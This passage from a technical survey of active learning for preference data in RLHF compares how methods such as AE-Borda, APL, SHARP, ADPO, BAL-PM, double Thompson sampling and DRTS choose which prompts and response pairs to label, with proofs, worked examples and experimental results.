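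One of the theorem's two assumptions is that the reward and the Borda function are both smooth, meaning that their norms under the kernel are at most a known constant $B$. Earlier work usually assumes this only for the reward. Mehta and colleagues checked the extra requirement on 1,000 random reward functions in each of several settings. With one-dimensional prompts and responses, the Borda function had a smaller norm than the reward 89% of the time, and in higher dimensions it always did. With no prompt and a one-dimensional response, it did only 16% of the time.

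The other assumption is that any gap in reward produces a gap in Borda value at least $1/L_1$ times as large. Mehta and colleagues state that the logistic function satisfies this, but that holds only when rewards have a limited range, because the function flattens out at both ends. $L_1$ can reach about 22 if rewards span 3 units and about 22,000 if they span 10, and the bound grows in proportion to $L_1$.

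The proof has five steps.

1. The random opponent makes each label equal to the Borda value plus noise that averages zero. A known result on kernel regression then supplies a $\beta_t$ for which, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every Borda value lies within its bounds in every round.
2. By the second assumption, the reward gap on any prompt $x$ is at most $L_1$ times the gap in Borda value.
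3. The final policy's response is worth at least the highest lower bound from any round $t$, and the best response is worth at most that round's highest upper bound. The Borda gap on $x$ is therefore at most $\alpha_t(x)$, for every $t$.
4. The learner labelled the prompt $x_t$ with the largest score, so $\alpha_t(x) \le \alpha_t(x_t)$. That score is in turn no larger than the full width of the interval around the optimistic response, $2\beta_t\sigma_t(x_t,y_t)$.
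5. The smallest of these widths is at most their average. The sum of the $\sigma_t^2$ is at most a constant times $\Phi_T$, which makes the average width of order $\beta_T\sqrt{\Phi_T/T}$. Since $\beta_T$ grows like $\sqrt{\Phi_T}$, the result is $\Phi_T/\sqrt{T}$.

Choosing the prompt matters in step 4, which extends the guarantee from labeled prompts to all others. If prompts were drawn at random, the argument would fail for a rare prompt on which the policy does badly.

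In the linear case, the rate can't be improved much. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, 2025) proves a lower bound of order $d/\sqrt{T}$ when the possible responses form a $d$-dimensional hypercube. It also introduces APO, which labels the most uncertain prompts and matches the lower bound up to a logarithmic factor and a constant that depends on the curvature of the logistic function.

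Mehta and colleagues tested AE-Borda on ten random reward functions with one-dimensional prompts and responses. Every method began with 25 random comparisons and continued to 500. One alternative picked both prompts and responses at random. Another picked prompts at random but responses optimistically, as AE-Borda does, so comparing it with AE-Borda isolates the effect of choosing the prompt. AE-Borda had the lowest regret on both the median prompt and the worst one. The reward functions were smooth by construction, which made the test very favourable to the theory.

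### From kernels to language models

AE-Borda-DPO, the version for language models, draws the opponents from the reference policy instead of uniformly at random. Almost any sentence beats a random string of tokens, so against random opponents every sensible response would have a Borda value near 1. Changing the opponents does no harm in principle, since the best response has the highest chance of winning against any fixed mix of opponents. AE-Borda-DPO also works in batches, because training a language model on one label at a time would be very inefficient. One training step runs as follows.

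1. Draw 96 prompts at random.
2. For each prompt, sample several candidate responses from the current policy and several opponents from the reference policy.
3. Use dropout to put upper and lower bounds on each candidate's average chance of beating the opponents, with DPO's implicit reward in the Bradley-Terry formula.
4. Compute $\alpha$ for each prompt from these bounds and keep the 32 highest.
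5. On each of those prompts, compare the candidate that has the highest upper bound with a randomly chosen opponent, then update the policy with one DPO step on the 32 labels.

The bounds can be very wide. In the earlier dropout example, the log-probability of a 100-token response had a margin of ±20. Mehta and colleagues multiply log-probabilities by 0.1 to get rewards, so the reward is uncertain by ±2. The lower bound compares the candidate's pessimistic reward with its opponents' optimistic ones. If the candidate and its opponents actually have equal rewards, each uncertain by ±2, its lower bound is $\sigma(-4)$, or about 2%. If most prompts have bounds this wide, their scores will all be close to the maximum, and small differences in length could decide which prompts get labels.

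The theorem does not cover AE-Borda-DPO. The dropout bounds are not guaranteed to contain the true values with a known probability. The learner maximises over a handful of sampled responses and 96 sampled prompts, whereas the proof requires the maximum over all responses and prompts. The final policy is the network trained with DPO, and no step ensures that it gives the response with the highest lower bound. The reasoning behind $\alpha$ still applies, but the evidence for the method has to come from experiments on trivia questions and public preference datasets.

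Stored datasets, in which each prompt comes with two ready-made responses and a label, need another version. Developers usually run supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, so an ideally trained reference policy would reproduce the winner for every prompt. Every stored response would then lose to the reference policy or tie with it, and the comparisons would teach nothing. AE-DPO avoids this by dropping the Borda function and bounding the implicit reward directly:

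$$\alpha(x) = \max_{y}\,\overline{r}(x,y) - \max_{y}\,\underline{r}(x,y),$$

where $\overline{r}$ and $\underline{r}$ are the upper and lower dropout bounds and $y$ ranges over the two stored responses. It keeps 32 prompts out of every 128. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that this gives up the guarantee, but argue that the guarantees available for kernel approximations of neural networks are not strong ones anyway.

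### Large margins or small ones

Dropout requires several runs of the model for every response. A signal that takes less compute is the margin $m = \hat r(x,y_1) - \hat r(x,y_2)$, the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards, which DPO computes anyway.

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, select the pairs with the largest margins. Their rule, APL, first keeps the prompts whose responses from the policy have the highest entropy, estimated from eight samples per prompt. In their experiment on summarising Reddit posts, they drew 8,192 prompts, kept the 2,048 with the highest entropy, generated two responses to each, and had GPT-4 label the 128 pairs with the largest $|m|$. They then retrained the policy from its starting weights on all the labels so far.

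The method selects high-entropy prompts because the policy is more likely to be wrong on them, and pairs with large margins because DPO makes its largest updates when a label contradicts a confident policy. The selected pairs included many confident errors, far more than random pairs did.

Muldrew and colleagues ran each configuration nine times with models of about 800 million parameters. The tasks were to complete film reviews positively, with win rates measured against the starting model, and to summarize Reddit posts, with win rates measured against human summaries.

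| Task and number of labels | Random | Margin only | Entropy, then margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 256 | 76% | 82% | 81% |
| Film reviews, 768 | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| Reddit summaries, 512 | 56% | 60% | 59% |

Standard errors are about one point or less, so the margin rule has a modest but fairly clear advantage, while the benefit of the entropy filter is doubtful. The methods performed about equally after the first 128 labels. This is expected because the policy still equals the reference policy when the first batch is chosen, so every margin is zero.

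A likely reason for these gains is that pairs with large margins contain responses that really differ, so the judge chooses between them consistently. When two responses are almost equally good, the labels are close to coin flips and their effects tend to cancel. The size of the updates does not fully explain the gains. DPO's two possible weights for a pair add up to 1, and the larger one applies only if the label contradicts the policy. A pair with a large margin therefore has a smaller average weight than a pair with a margin of zero, where both weights are 0.5, unless the policy's confident predictions are wrong more than half the time.

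In *Sharpe Ratio-Guided Active Learning for Preference Optimization in RLHF*, Belakaria, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) derive the opposite rule from the same gradient. The DPO update can take one of two forms, depending on which response the rater prefers. Their acquisition function is the Sharpe ratio of the update's size, which is its mean divided by its standard deviation. The ratio comes from finance, where it is applied to investment returns. A high ratio means that the update will be substantial whichever response the rater prefers.

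Computing both gradients for every pair would be slow, but they lie along the same line and differ in length only by the weights $\sigma(-m)$ and $\sigma(m)$. Everything else cancels from the ratio. SHARP, the basic version, treats both answers as equally likely. The mean weight is then $\tfrac12$ and the standard deviation is $\tfrac12\tanh(|m|/2)$, which gives

$$\text{SHARP} = \frac{1}{\tanh(|m|/2)}.$$

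W-SHARP takes the probabilities of the two answers from the policy's own Bradley-Terry forecast, and the ratio becomes $1/\sinh(|m|/2)$.

| Margin $\lvert m\rvert$ | SHARP score | W-SHARP score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 2.16 | 1.92 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 0.47 |

Both scores fall steadily as the margin grows, so the two versions rank any batch of pairs identically, with the smallest margins first. Belakaria and colleagues found that the versions performed about equally well, and suggest that a prior forecast of the rater's choice may be unnecessary. The identical rankings offer a simpler explanation. The Sharpe ratio therefore picks the same pairs as the old smallest-margin rule and, like that rule, cannot tell missing data from a true tie.

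In experiments with three models of up to eight billion parameters and two public preference datasets, SHARP and W-SHARP chose 64 pairs from every 384, up to a total of 28,672. They improved the models' win rate against the datasets' preferred responses by up to 5% over random selection.

Neither group compared its rule with the other's. APL chose a few hundred fresh responses and retrained the policy to convergence after each batch, while SHARP chose tens of thousands of stored pairs and took one gradient step per batch. Because the conditions were so different, the gains over random selection do not settle which margins are better.

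Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) take a middle position in *Active Reward Modeling*, arguing that a good set of comparisons should combine moderate reward differences with broad coverage of the model's representation space. A one-feature example shows why moderate differences can be best. Suppose the reward is $\theta$ times a feature, and the two responses differ by $\varphi$ in that feature. The information that a label gives about $\theta$ is proportional to $u^2\sigma(u)\sigma(-u)$, where $u = \theta\varphi$ is the reward gap. This expression peaks at about 0.44 for a gap of about 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time. It is only about 0.06 for a gap of 0.5, because the responses differ too little to reveal the weight on the feature, and about 0.09 for a gap of 6, because the result is almost certain in advance.

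### Asking only when unsure

In a chat service, the learner doesn't choose which prompts arrive and may only be able to decide whether to request a label. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) analyses this case for rewards that are a weighted sum of $d$ known features. Its algorithm, APPO, optimistically estimates how much better each response is than a random one and picks the response with the highest estimate. It then measures uncertainty about the pair as $\sqrt{\varphi^\top V^{-1}\varphi}$, the square root of the novelty measure introduced earlier. If the uncertainty is below a threshold $\Gamma$, APPO shows the pair without asking for feedback. Otherwise, it replaces the first response with a sample from the current policy, requests a label and updates.

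The analysis assumes that on every prompt, each suboptimal response falls short of the best by at least $\Delta > 0$. The total regret, counted only on the first response of each pair, is then $\tilde O(d^2/\Delta)$, and the number of labels is $\tilde O(d^2/\Delta^2)$, where $\tilde O$ hides logarithmic factors. Neither bound grows with the number of rounds $T$. If $\Gamma$ were zero, APPO would request a label in every round and its regret would grow like $d\sqrt{T}$.

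Ji and colleagues set $\Gamma$ low enough that whenever APPO skips a label, its optimistic estimate for the chosen response is too high by less than $\Delta$. The chosen response then falls short of the best one by less than $\Delta$. Since no response has a shortfall between zero and $\Delta$, the chosen response must be the best, and skipped rounds add nothing to the total shortfall. Each label reduces the uncertainty in some direction of the feature space, so only a limited number of pairs can have uncertainty above $\Gamma$.

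The gap assumption is hard to accept for language models. Two paraphrases of the best answer may have almost the same reward, and halving $\Delta$ quadruples the bound on the number of labels. APPO also requires $\Delta$ in advance to set its threshold. Ji and colleagues suggest trying a grid of values if $\Delta$ is unknown.

Their practical version, ADPO, trains a language model with DPO and replaces the uncertainty measure with the margin. ADPO requests a label when $|m|$ is below a threshold and otherwise trains on the policy's own prediction as though a rater had given it. (The printed formula reverses these cases, but the description in the text and the label counts, which rise with the threshold, match this version.) Ji and colleagues say that their theory does not apply to ADPO. One reason is the switch from uncertainty to the margin. APPO's uncertainty about a pair shrinks as similar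 pairs receive labels, but the margin between two equally good responses can stay near zero indefinitely, so ADPO may keep requesting labels for such pairs.

APL sends confident predictions to a rater to look for mistakes, while ADPO trains on them, which strengthens any mistakes. ADPO's approach is sound only if the policy is usually right when its margin is large. In experiments, ADPO needed about half as many labels as ordinary DPO.

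### Pairs whose order is still undecided

The rules based on margins ignore how precise the margin estimate is. In classical statistics, G-optimal design reduces the largest uncertainty over all pairs, and D-optimal design reduces the overall uncertainty about the reward model's parameters, but neither considers whether a pair's order is already clear. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) uses both the margin and its uncertainty, aiming to learn a reward model that puts every stored pair in the right order.

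Suppose the estimated margin is 2.0 ± 1.5 for one pair and 0.2 ± 0.6 for another. The first is more uncertain, but its margin is positive anywhere in the interval, so its order is settled. The greedy rule of Zhao and Jun scores each pair by the width of its interval minus the size of its estimated margin:

$$D_t(z) - |z^\top\hat\theta_t|,$$

where $z$ is the difference in features between the two responses, $\hat\theta_t$ is the estimated weight on each feature and $D_t$ is the half-width of the confidence interval. The first pair scores −0.5 and the second 0.4, so the second gets the label. AE-Borda passes over prompt C in the earlier table for a similar reason.

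Zhao and Jun work out how many labels this can save in a simple case with $d$ independent pairs, where one pair has a small margin $\epsilon$ and the rest have a margin of 1. Determining a pair's order takes a number of labels proportional to one over its squared margin. A G-optimal rule spreads its labels almost evenly, so it needs on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ in total. The greedy rule stops labeling each easy pair once its order is clear, so it needs on the order of $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. For 100 pairs and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the G-optimal rule needs 10,000 labels and the greedy rule needs 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

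They also propose a more elaborate algorithm with a guarantee that depends on how hard the particular set of pairs is. It chooses what share $\lambda_z$ of the labels to spend on each pair by solving

$$\min_\lambda \max_z \frac{z^\top H(\lambda)^{-1} z}{(z^\top\theta^*)^2},$$

where $\theta^*$ holds the true weights and $H(\lambda)$ measures the information that the labels provide. The numerator is the uncertainty about a pair's margin, and the denominator is the squared margin, so close pairs get more attention. Since $\theta^*$ is unknown, the algorithm starts with a rough estimate and works in rounds. Each round halves the margin that it can resolve and drops the pairs it has settled. At the end it has to collect labels on the whole list of chosen pairs again, because the confidence bound is valid only if the choice of pairs did not depend on the labels used for the final fit.

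The main term in the required number of labels is $\rho^*$, the minimum value of this expression. Zhao and Jun prove a lower bound for any method that reliably orders all pairs, and $\rho^*$ is at most $1/(8\kappa_B)$ times the main quantity in that bound, where $\kappa_B = \sigma(B)\sigma(-B)$ and $B$ is now the largest true margin. This factor is about 3 if the largest margin is 3, and about 50 if it is 6.

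The experiments trained only a linear reward head on features from a frozen language model, Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma 2. On a public dataset of helpful and harmless responses, with 50 pairs labelled at a time and results averaged over 50 runs, the greedy rule predicted held-out preferences better than random selection, the smallest-margin rule, APO and two other methods. D-optimal design did well early and then stalled, while the smallest-margin rule started slowly and caught up later. This fits the formula, whose first term resembles the D-optimal criterion and whose second term is the margin.

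A second test used the reward models to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models, used as judges, rated the greedy rule's picks above those of all five alternatives at three labelling budgets, though some confidence intervals included zero. On artificial data, the more elaborate algorithm settled more pairs than the same five alternatives. The smallest-margin rule did much worse than the rest there, because it used its labels on hard pairs that all differed in the same direction and so gained little information about the others.

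Zhao and Jun did not fine-tune a language model in these tests, and they leave open how a better reward model would affect the final policy. Their goal also differs from that of Mehta and colleagues. Zhao and Jun object that the worst-case gap can be zero for a reward model that finds the best response but misorders the second and third. This error matters in reinforcement learning because the reward model has to score whatever the policy produces. But ordering every pair correctly requires the most labels for near-ties. A margin of 0.1 corresponds to a 52.5% preference, and a policy that gets such a pair wrong loses very little. AE-Borda stops requesting labels for these prompts once the data establish that both responses are good.

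### Near-duplicates in a batch

Most of these rules score one candidate at a time, while raters work in batches. Suppose ten of the prompts in a pool are versions of the same question about tax law, and the reward model is uncertain about the subject. All ten get high scores. A label on the first would lower the scores of the other nine, but the learner computes the scores before any labels arrive, so it selects all ten. The risk of such repetition is greater when a rule keeps a smaller fraction of its candidates. AE-Borda-DPO keeps a third of a random batch, which limits the repetition, whereas APL keeps one pair in sixteen after its entropy filter.

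In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) selected the pairs with the highest information gain from a dataset of Reddit summaries, which had about 93,000 labelled pairs but only about 14,000 distinct prompts. They estimated information gain using an ensemble of small networks on a frozen seven-billion-parameter model. Only about 70% of the prompts in each batch were distinct, and the method did no better than random selection on new Reddit posts. Scoring whole batches jointly would in principle prevent this repetition, but there are far too many possible batches to score, and even approximations take a lot of compute.

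Their remedy, BAL-PM, adds a term that rewards variety among the selected prompts. Each candidate's score is

$$\hat U(x,y_1,y_2) + \beta\left[\log D(x) - \frac{1}{d}\,\psi\big(n(x)+1\big)\right],$$

where $\hat U$ is the information gain and $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term. The language model represents each prompt as a point in a $d$-dimensional space. $D(x)$ is twice the distance from the prompt to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the whole dataset, so it is large for unusual prompts. The count $n(x)$ is the number of already selected prompts within half of $D(x)$, and $\psi$ is the digamma function, which behaves much like a logarithm. Selecting one tax question raises $n(x)$ for the others nearby and lowers their scores at once. The update needs no labels and no retraining, so BAL-PM can fill a batch one pair at a time.

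Nearly every batch that BAL-PM selected contained only distinct prompts until the supply of prompts began to run out. It needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict preferences equally well on new Reddit posts, and 68% fewer on summaries of news articles, which the training data did not include. It also outperformed three methods that reduce repetition by adding randomness to the selection. With base models of 70 and 140 billion parameters, BAL-PM still needed 31% to 33% fewer labels on Reddit posts, and selecting by information gain alone still showed no benefit.

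Melo and colleagues measured only how well the preference model predicted people's choices and did not train a policy with it. They also warn that BAL-PM depends on the quality of the language model's representations. If nonsensical prompts are scattered across the representation space instead of clustered together, each one looks novel, and the variety term would lead BAL-PM to select them for labeling.

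## Choosing which two responses to compare

For any one prompt, the learner can sample many candidate responses but usually gets a label on only two. A hundred candidates make 4,950 pairs. Rules for picking a pair differ mostly in how they treat responses that the reward model scores poorly. Most try to avoid such responses, one selects them if their scores are uncertain, and two recent rules aim to put one in every pair. Experiments have ranked these rules inconsistently. Double Thompson sampling clearly won a 2024 comparison but did worse than random selection in one from 2026.

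### The rules on one example

Suppose a prompt has four candidate responses and the reward model is an ensemble with two members.

| Response | Member 1's score | Member 2's score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| B | 1.5 | 2 | 1.75 |
| C | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| D | −2 | 0 | −1 |

Both members rate A and B as good and C and D as poor. They disagree about whether A or B is better, and disagree more strongly about whether C or D is better.

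Passive sampling does not use the scores. If the policy is equally likely to write each response, every pair has a one-in-six chance of going to the rater.

Boltzmann exploration uses a single estimated reward $\bar r$ for each response, here the average. It picks responses with probability proportional to $e^{\bar r/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the temperature, and never picks the same one twice. At $\tau = 1$, it compares A and B 83% of the time. Lower temperatures bring this close to 100%, and very high ones turn the rule into passive sampling.

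Infomax converts each member's scores into Bradley-Terry probabilities and picks the pair on which those probabilities vary most.

| Pair | Probability under member 1 | Probability under member 2 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.015 |
| C beats D | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.145 |
| A beats C | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.002 |
| A beats D | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.007 |

The pairs of B with C and D mirror the last two rows, so infomax picks C and D, the two poor responses. Dwaracherla and colleagues' listing of infomax computes each probability as $R/(R+R')$, where $R$ and $R'$ are the two rewards. This must be a misprint, since rewards can be negative, and under member 2 the formula would give A a probability of −3 of beating C. The correct form is $e^R/(e^R+e^{R'})$, which matches the loss function in the same paper and gives 0.97.

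Double Thompson sampling draws one ensemble member at random and picks the response that member scores highest. It then draws members again until one scores a different response highest, and picks that as the second response. Member 1 scores A highest and member 2 scores B highest, so the rule always compares A and B. If all members score the same response highest, the rule picks the second response at random after a set number of attempts.

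Boltzmann exploration and double Thompson sampling usually choose the same pair from these four responses, but adding a fifth can make their choices differ. Suppose member 1 gives response E a score of 3 and member 2 gives it −1. E's average is 1, so Boltzmann exploration at a low temperature still compares A and B. Double Thompson sampling compares E and B, because E is the best response if member 1 is right.

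Wu and Liu introduced double Thompson sampling in 2016 for a fixed set of $K$ actions. The original rule, as listed in *Statistical Consequences of Dueling Bandits* (2021), counts how often each action has beaten each other one and draws plausible win probabilities from those counts. It picks the action that wins the most comparisons in that draw, then makes a fresh draw to find a strong opponent for it. The action can be its own opponent, which adds no regret once it is clearly the best. According to the survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018), the expected regret after $T$ rounds is at most of order $K^2 \log T$. Win counts are of little use for language models because almost every prompt produces new responses. Dwaracherla and colleagues instead draw reward functions from an ensemble, and they require the two responses to be different.

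With only two members, comparing C and D also helps to rank A and B, so infomax is less wasteful than it looks in the example. If a rater prefers C to D, the probability that member 1 is right rises from 50% to 88%, and member 1 also ranks A above B. A vote for A over B would raise that probability only to 62%. Infomax wastes labels if the members' errors on poor responses are unrelated to their errors on good ones, which is more plausible in a larger ensemble.

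Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) and DeltaUCB look for a large gap in quality. *ActiveUltraFeedback* introduced both rules. DRTS picks the best response under one random draw of the rewards and the worst response under another. In the example it compares A or B with C or D, and each of the four combinations is equally likely. DeltaUCB involves no random draws. It gives each response an upper bound $\overline r$ and a lower bound $\underline r$, which are the ensemble's average plus and minus a multiple of its standard deviation, and picks the ordered pair that maximises

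$$\sigma(\overline r_j - \underline r_k).$$

This is the most optimistic estimate of the chance that response $j$ beats response $k$. Bounds one standard deviation either side of the average are, in this example, the two members' scores. A has an upper bound of 2 and C a lower bound of −2, so the optimistic chance that A beats C is $\sigma(4)$, or 98%. The other three pairings of a good response with a poor one also get 98%, while C against D gets 88% and A against B gets 62%.

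### A tenfold saving with double Thompson sampling

Dwaracherla and colleagues produced the first large result for rules of this kind. In each round, their learner received 32 prompts from Anthropic's public dataset of requests for help. Gemini Nano wrote 100 candidate responses to each prompt, one of the rules picked two, and a simulated rater chose between them. The reward model then trained on a store of at most 3,200 recent labels.

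The simulated rater was another reward model, built on the much larger Gemini Pro and trained on human choices, which it predicted correctly about 75% of the time. It labeled each pair by drawing the winner at random with the Bradley-Terry probability, so two labels for the same pair agreed only 62% of the time on average. A rater who picks one response three times out of four would agree with itself at about that rate.

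The experiment left the language model unchanged. To test a rule, Dwaracherla and colleagues had Gemini Nano write 100 responses to each of 2,048 new prompts and used the trained reward model to pick the best. The simulated rater then compared this response with one ordinary response from Gemini Nano. Best-of-100 selection replaces fine-tuning in this test and avoids the many settings that reinforcement learning requires.

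Double Thompson sampling had the highest win rate, averaged over five runs. It matched the performance of passive sampling at 30,000 labels with about a tenth as many. Boltzmann exploration, which worked best at low temperatures, did best among the rules that use no uncertainty estimate but fell well short of double Thompson sampling. Infomax did very well in the early rounds but later fell far behind. Almost any information about the reward function probably helps at the start, whereas later only the order of the best responses affects which one the reward model scores highest.

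Dwaracherla and colleagues follow one prompt through training to show what the uncertainty estimate can add. The simulated rater preferred one response to another with 57.5% probability. At some points the ensemble predicted the opposite order, but its confidence interval still extended above 50%. Double Thompson sampling kept gathering relevant labels, and after 40,000 queries the ensemble predicted the right order, while the reward model trained with Boltzmann exploration still predicted the wrong one. This single chosen example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often it matters.

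The saving grew with the number of labels, and Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it could reach several orders of magnitude with billions of interactions. That projection may not hold, because the win rate levelled off under every rule, which they attribute to the reward model's limited capacity. The same simulated rater supplied the labels and judged the final responses, so the experiment measured how quickly the model learned that rater's preferences under each rule.

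### Learning from the difference between two weak responses

DRTS and DeltaUCB draw on the delta learning hypothesis, a finding about training data that does not involve uncertainty (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, 2025). The hypothesis is that a model can improve by learning to prefer a weak response to an even weaker one. This can work even if the model already writes better responses than either, so that imitating the preferred response would make it worse.

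An artificial test used the number of bold headings in a response as the measure of quality. A three-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 5.9 headings per response on average. Supervised fine-tuning on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which a response with three headings was preferred to one with two raised it to 81.1, and almost every word became a heading. When the preferences were reversed, the average fell to 1.1, and when both responses had three headings, it hardly changed. The model had learned the direction of the difference between the responses and continued far beyond the heading counts in the data.

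Geng and colleagues then applied the idea to Tulu-3-8B-SFT, an open eight-billion-parameter model that had already had supervised fine-tuning. Every preferred response came from a three-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and every rejected one from the 1.5-billion-parameter version, and no judge read the responses. DPO on these pairs raised the average over eleven benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tulu 3 preference data, whose GPT-4o ratings cost about $10,000, raised it to 63.0.

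A simple mathematical model shows how two poor teachers can improve a better student. Each is a linear classifier, which labels a point by the side of a plane it falls on. Let $\alpha$ be the cosine of the angle between a classifier's direction and the correct direction, so that a higher $\alpha$ means higher accuracy. Training pushes the student towards the labels of the better teacher, with cosine $\alpha_c$, and away from those of the worse one, with cosine $\alpha_r$. The student therefore moves along the difference between the teachers' directions, and this difference points partly towards the correct direction whenever $\alpha_c > \alpha_r$. Geng and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the student improves if

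$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, s.$$

Here $\alpha_0$ is the student's cosine, and $s$ measures how closely the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's error. Suppose the teachers have cosines of 0.5 and 0.3 (accuracies of 67% and 60%) and the student has a cosine of 0.8 (an accuracy of 80%). The left side is then 0.072, so the student improves if $s$ is below 0.09. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are almost perpendicular, so $s$ is usually close to zero. The result also requires enough dimensions and the right amount of training. A student that trains too long picks up the teachers' errors.

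To find out how large the gap should be, Geng and colleagues trained the same model on each of the 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. GPT-4o rated samples of the responses from 1 to 5. Benchmark scores rose with the average rating gap up to about 0.55, then levelled off. Two pairings left the model worse than before training. In both, the preferred responses came from the 72-billion-parameter model, while the rejected ones came from the 32-billion model in one pairing and the 14-billion model in the other. The probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses fell during this training. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was teaching the model to avoid responses much better than its own.

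### Thirty models and one judge

*ActiveUltraFeedback*, which ETH Zurich researchers presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, compares gap-seeking rules with bandit rules. Thirty open-weight models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, each responded to about 60,000 prompts. An epistemic neural network estimated the rewards, and a rule picked two of the thirty responses to each prompt. The 235-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model then scored both from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, and the response with the higher average was treated as preferred.

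The researchers used each finished dataset to train a policy with DPO and a reward model, both starting from Tulu-3-8B-SFT. They tested the policy on mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and open-ended questions. They tested the reward model on RewardBench 2, which measures how well reward models recognise better responses. The starting scores were 0.506 on average for the policy and 0.290 for the reward model. The table gives the gains over these scores and the judge's average ratings of the selected responses.

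| Rule | Policy, mean gain | Reward model, gain | Rating of preferred responses | Rating of rejected responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | +0.046 | +0.278 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Infomax | +0.016 | +0.297 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| DRTS | +0.127 | +0.312 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.339 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| Fixed pairing, large over small | +0.137 | +0.100 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
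| Judge's best against its worst | +0.111 | +0.318 | 4.9 | 1.6 |

Double Thompson sampling found excellent responses, as Wu and Liu designed it to, but it paired them with others that were nearly as good. *ActiveUltraFeedback* concludes that finding the best response is a different task from making a good training pair. MaxMinLCB, another bandit rule that looks for the response with the best worst-case chance against any rival, had the same problem and gained only 0.016. Infomax, by contrast, mostly chose small, older models because their quality was erratic and hard to predict, so even its preferred responses were mediocre.

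The fixed pairing, which follows Geng and colleagues, always prefers the response from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model to the one from the 0.6-billion-parameter model, so it needs no judge. It produced the best policy but by far the worst reward model. *ActiveUltraFeedback* attributes the poor reward model to a lack of variety in the data. When the same two models write every pair, a reward model can fit the labels by recognising the larger model's style, which helps little in scoring responses from other models.

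DRTS and DeltaUCB also needed less data. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs did better than policies trained on 60,000 pairs from random selection or the bandit rules. Reward models benefited less, needing about 40,000 pairs to match training on the full original dataset. The advantage for policies also held on three other collections of prompts, where DRTS gained 0.088 to 0.107, compared with 0.033 to 0.052 for random selection.

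The gap-seeking rules' lead is less certain than it appears in the table. About half of DRTS's mean gain comes from the open-ended questions in the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark. Without them, the mean gain is +0.083 for DRTS, +0.077 for the fixed pairing and +0.036 for random selection. When the researchers repeated the two gap-seeking rules with five random seeds, the average gains fell to +0.114 for DRTS and +0.101 for DeltaUCB, still more than double random selection's gain. On RewardBench 2, however, the five-seed averages were +0.277 and +0.282, almost identical to the single result for random selection, so it is doubtful that these rules produce better reward models.

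The comparison also does not show how much the uncertainty estimates contribute, because it omits a rule that pairs the responses with the highest and lowest average predictions and ignores the ensemble's disagreement. Such a rule might do just as well. Pairing the responses that the judge actually rated best and worst takes thirty ratings per prompt, but the resulting policy was no better than the one DRTS produced with two. Knowing the rewards more accurately therefore seems to add little once the gap between the two responses' rewards is large.

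### Other training algorithms

The ranking depends partly on DPO. The researchers also trained policies on the same data with two related algorithms. IPO maximises the win rate against a fixed policy, and SimPO adjusts its implicit reward for response length.

| Rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | +0.046 | +0.123 | +0.166 |
| Infomax | +0.016 | −0.264 | +0.013 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.128 | +0.103 |
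| DRTS | +0.127 | +0.158 | +0.181 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.126 | +0.175 |
| Fixed pairing, large over small | +0.137 | +0.098 | +0.145 |

Random pairs with SimPO produced a larger gain than any rule in the table did with DPO, so changing the training algorithm helped more than changing the pairs. DRTS's lead over random selection shrank from 0.081 with DPO to 0.035 with IPO and 0.015 with SimPO. The SimPO lead could be due to chance, since SimPO's results had a standard deviation of 0.015 between seeds in a separate stability test. The gap-seeking rules still reached their best scores with far fewer pairs, while random selection and double Thompson sampling did well only with large datasets.

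Double Thompson sampling also slightly outperformed random selection under IPO, which is evidence against the general claim that its pairs are poor training data. The fixed pairing ranked first under DPO but below random selection under both alternatives. Infomax did worst with IPO, where the policy's mathematics score fell from 0.758 to almost zero.

### How large the gap should be

Part of the explanation for DPO's need for a gap comes from Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of preferred responses in the data and $\pi_l$ that of rejected ones. If the two responses in a pair are independent given the prompt, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

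$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

If a kind of response is equally common among the preferred and the rejected responses, the ratio of the two frequencies is 1, and the DPO objective doesn't favor making that kind more or less likely. Double Thompson sampling draws both responses from the same few strong models, which pushes the ratio towards 1. DRTS instead pairs a response from a strong model with one from a weak model, which keeps the ratio further from 1.

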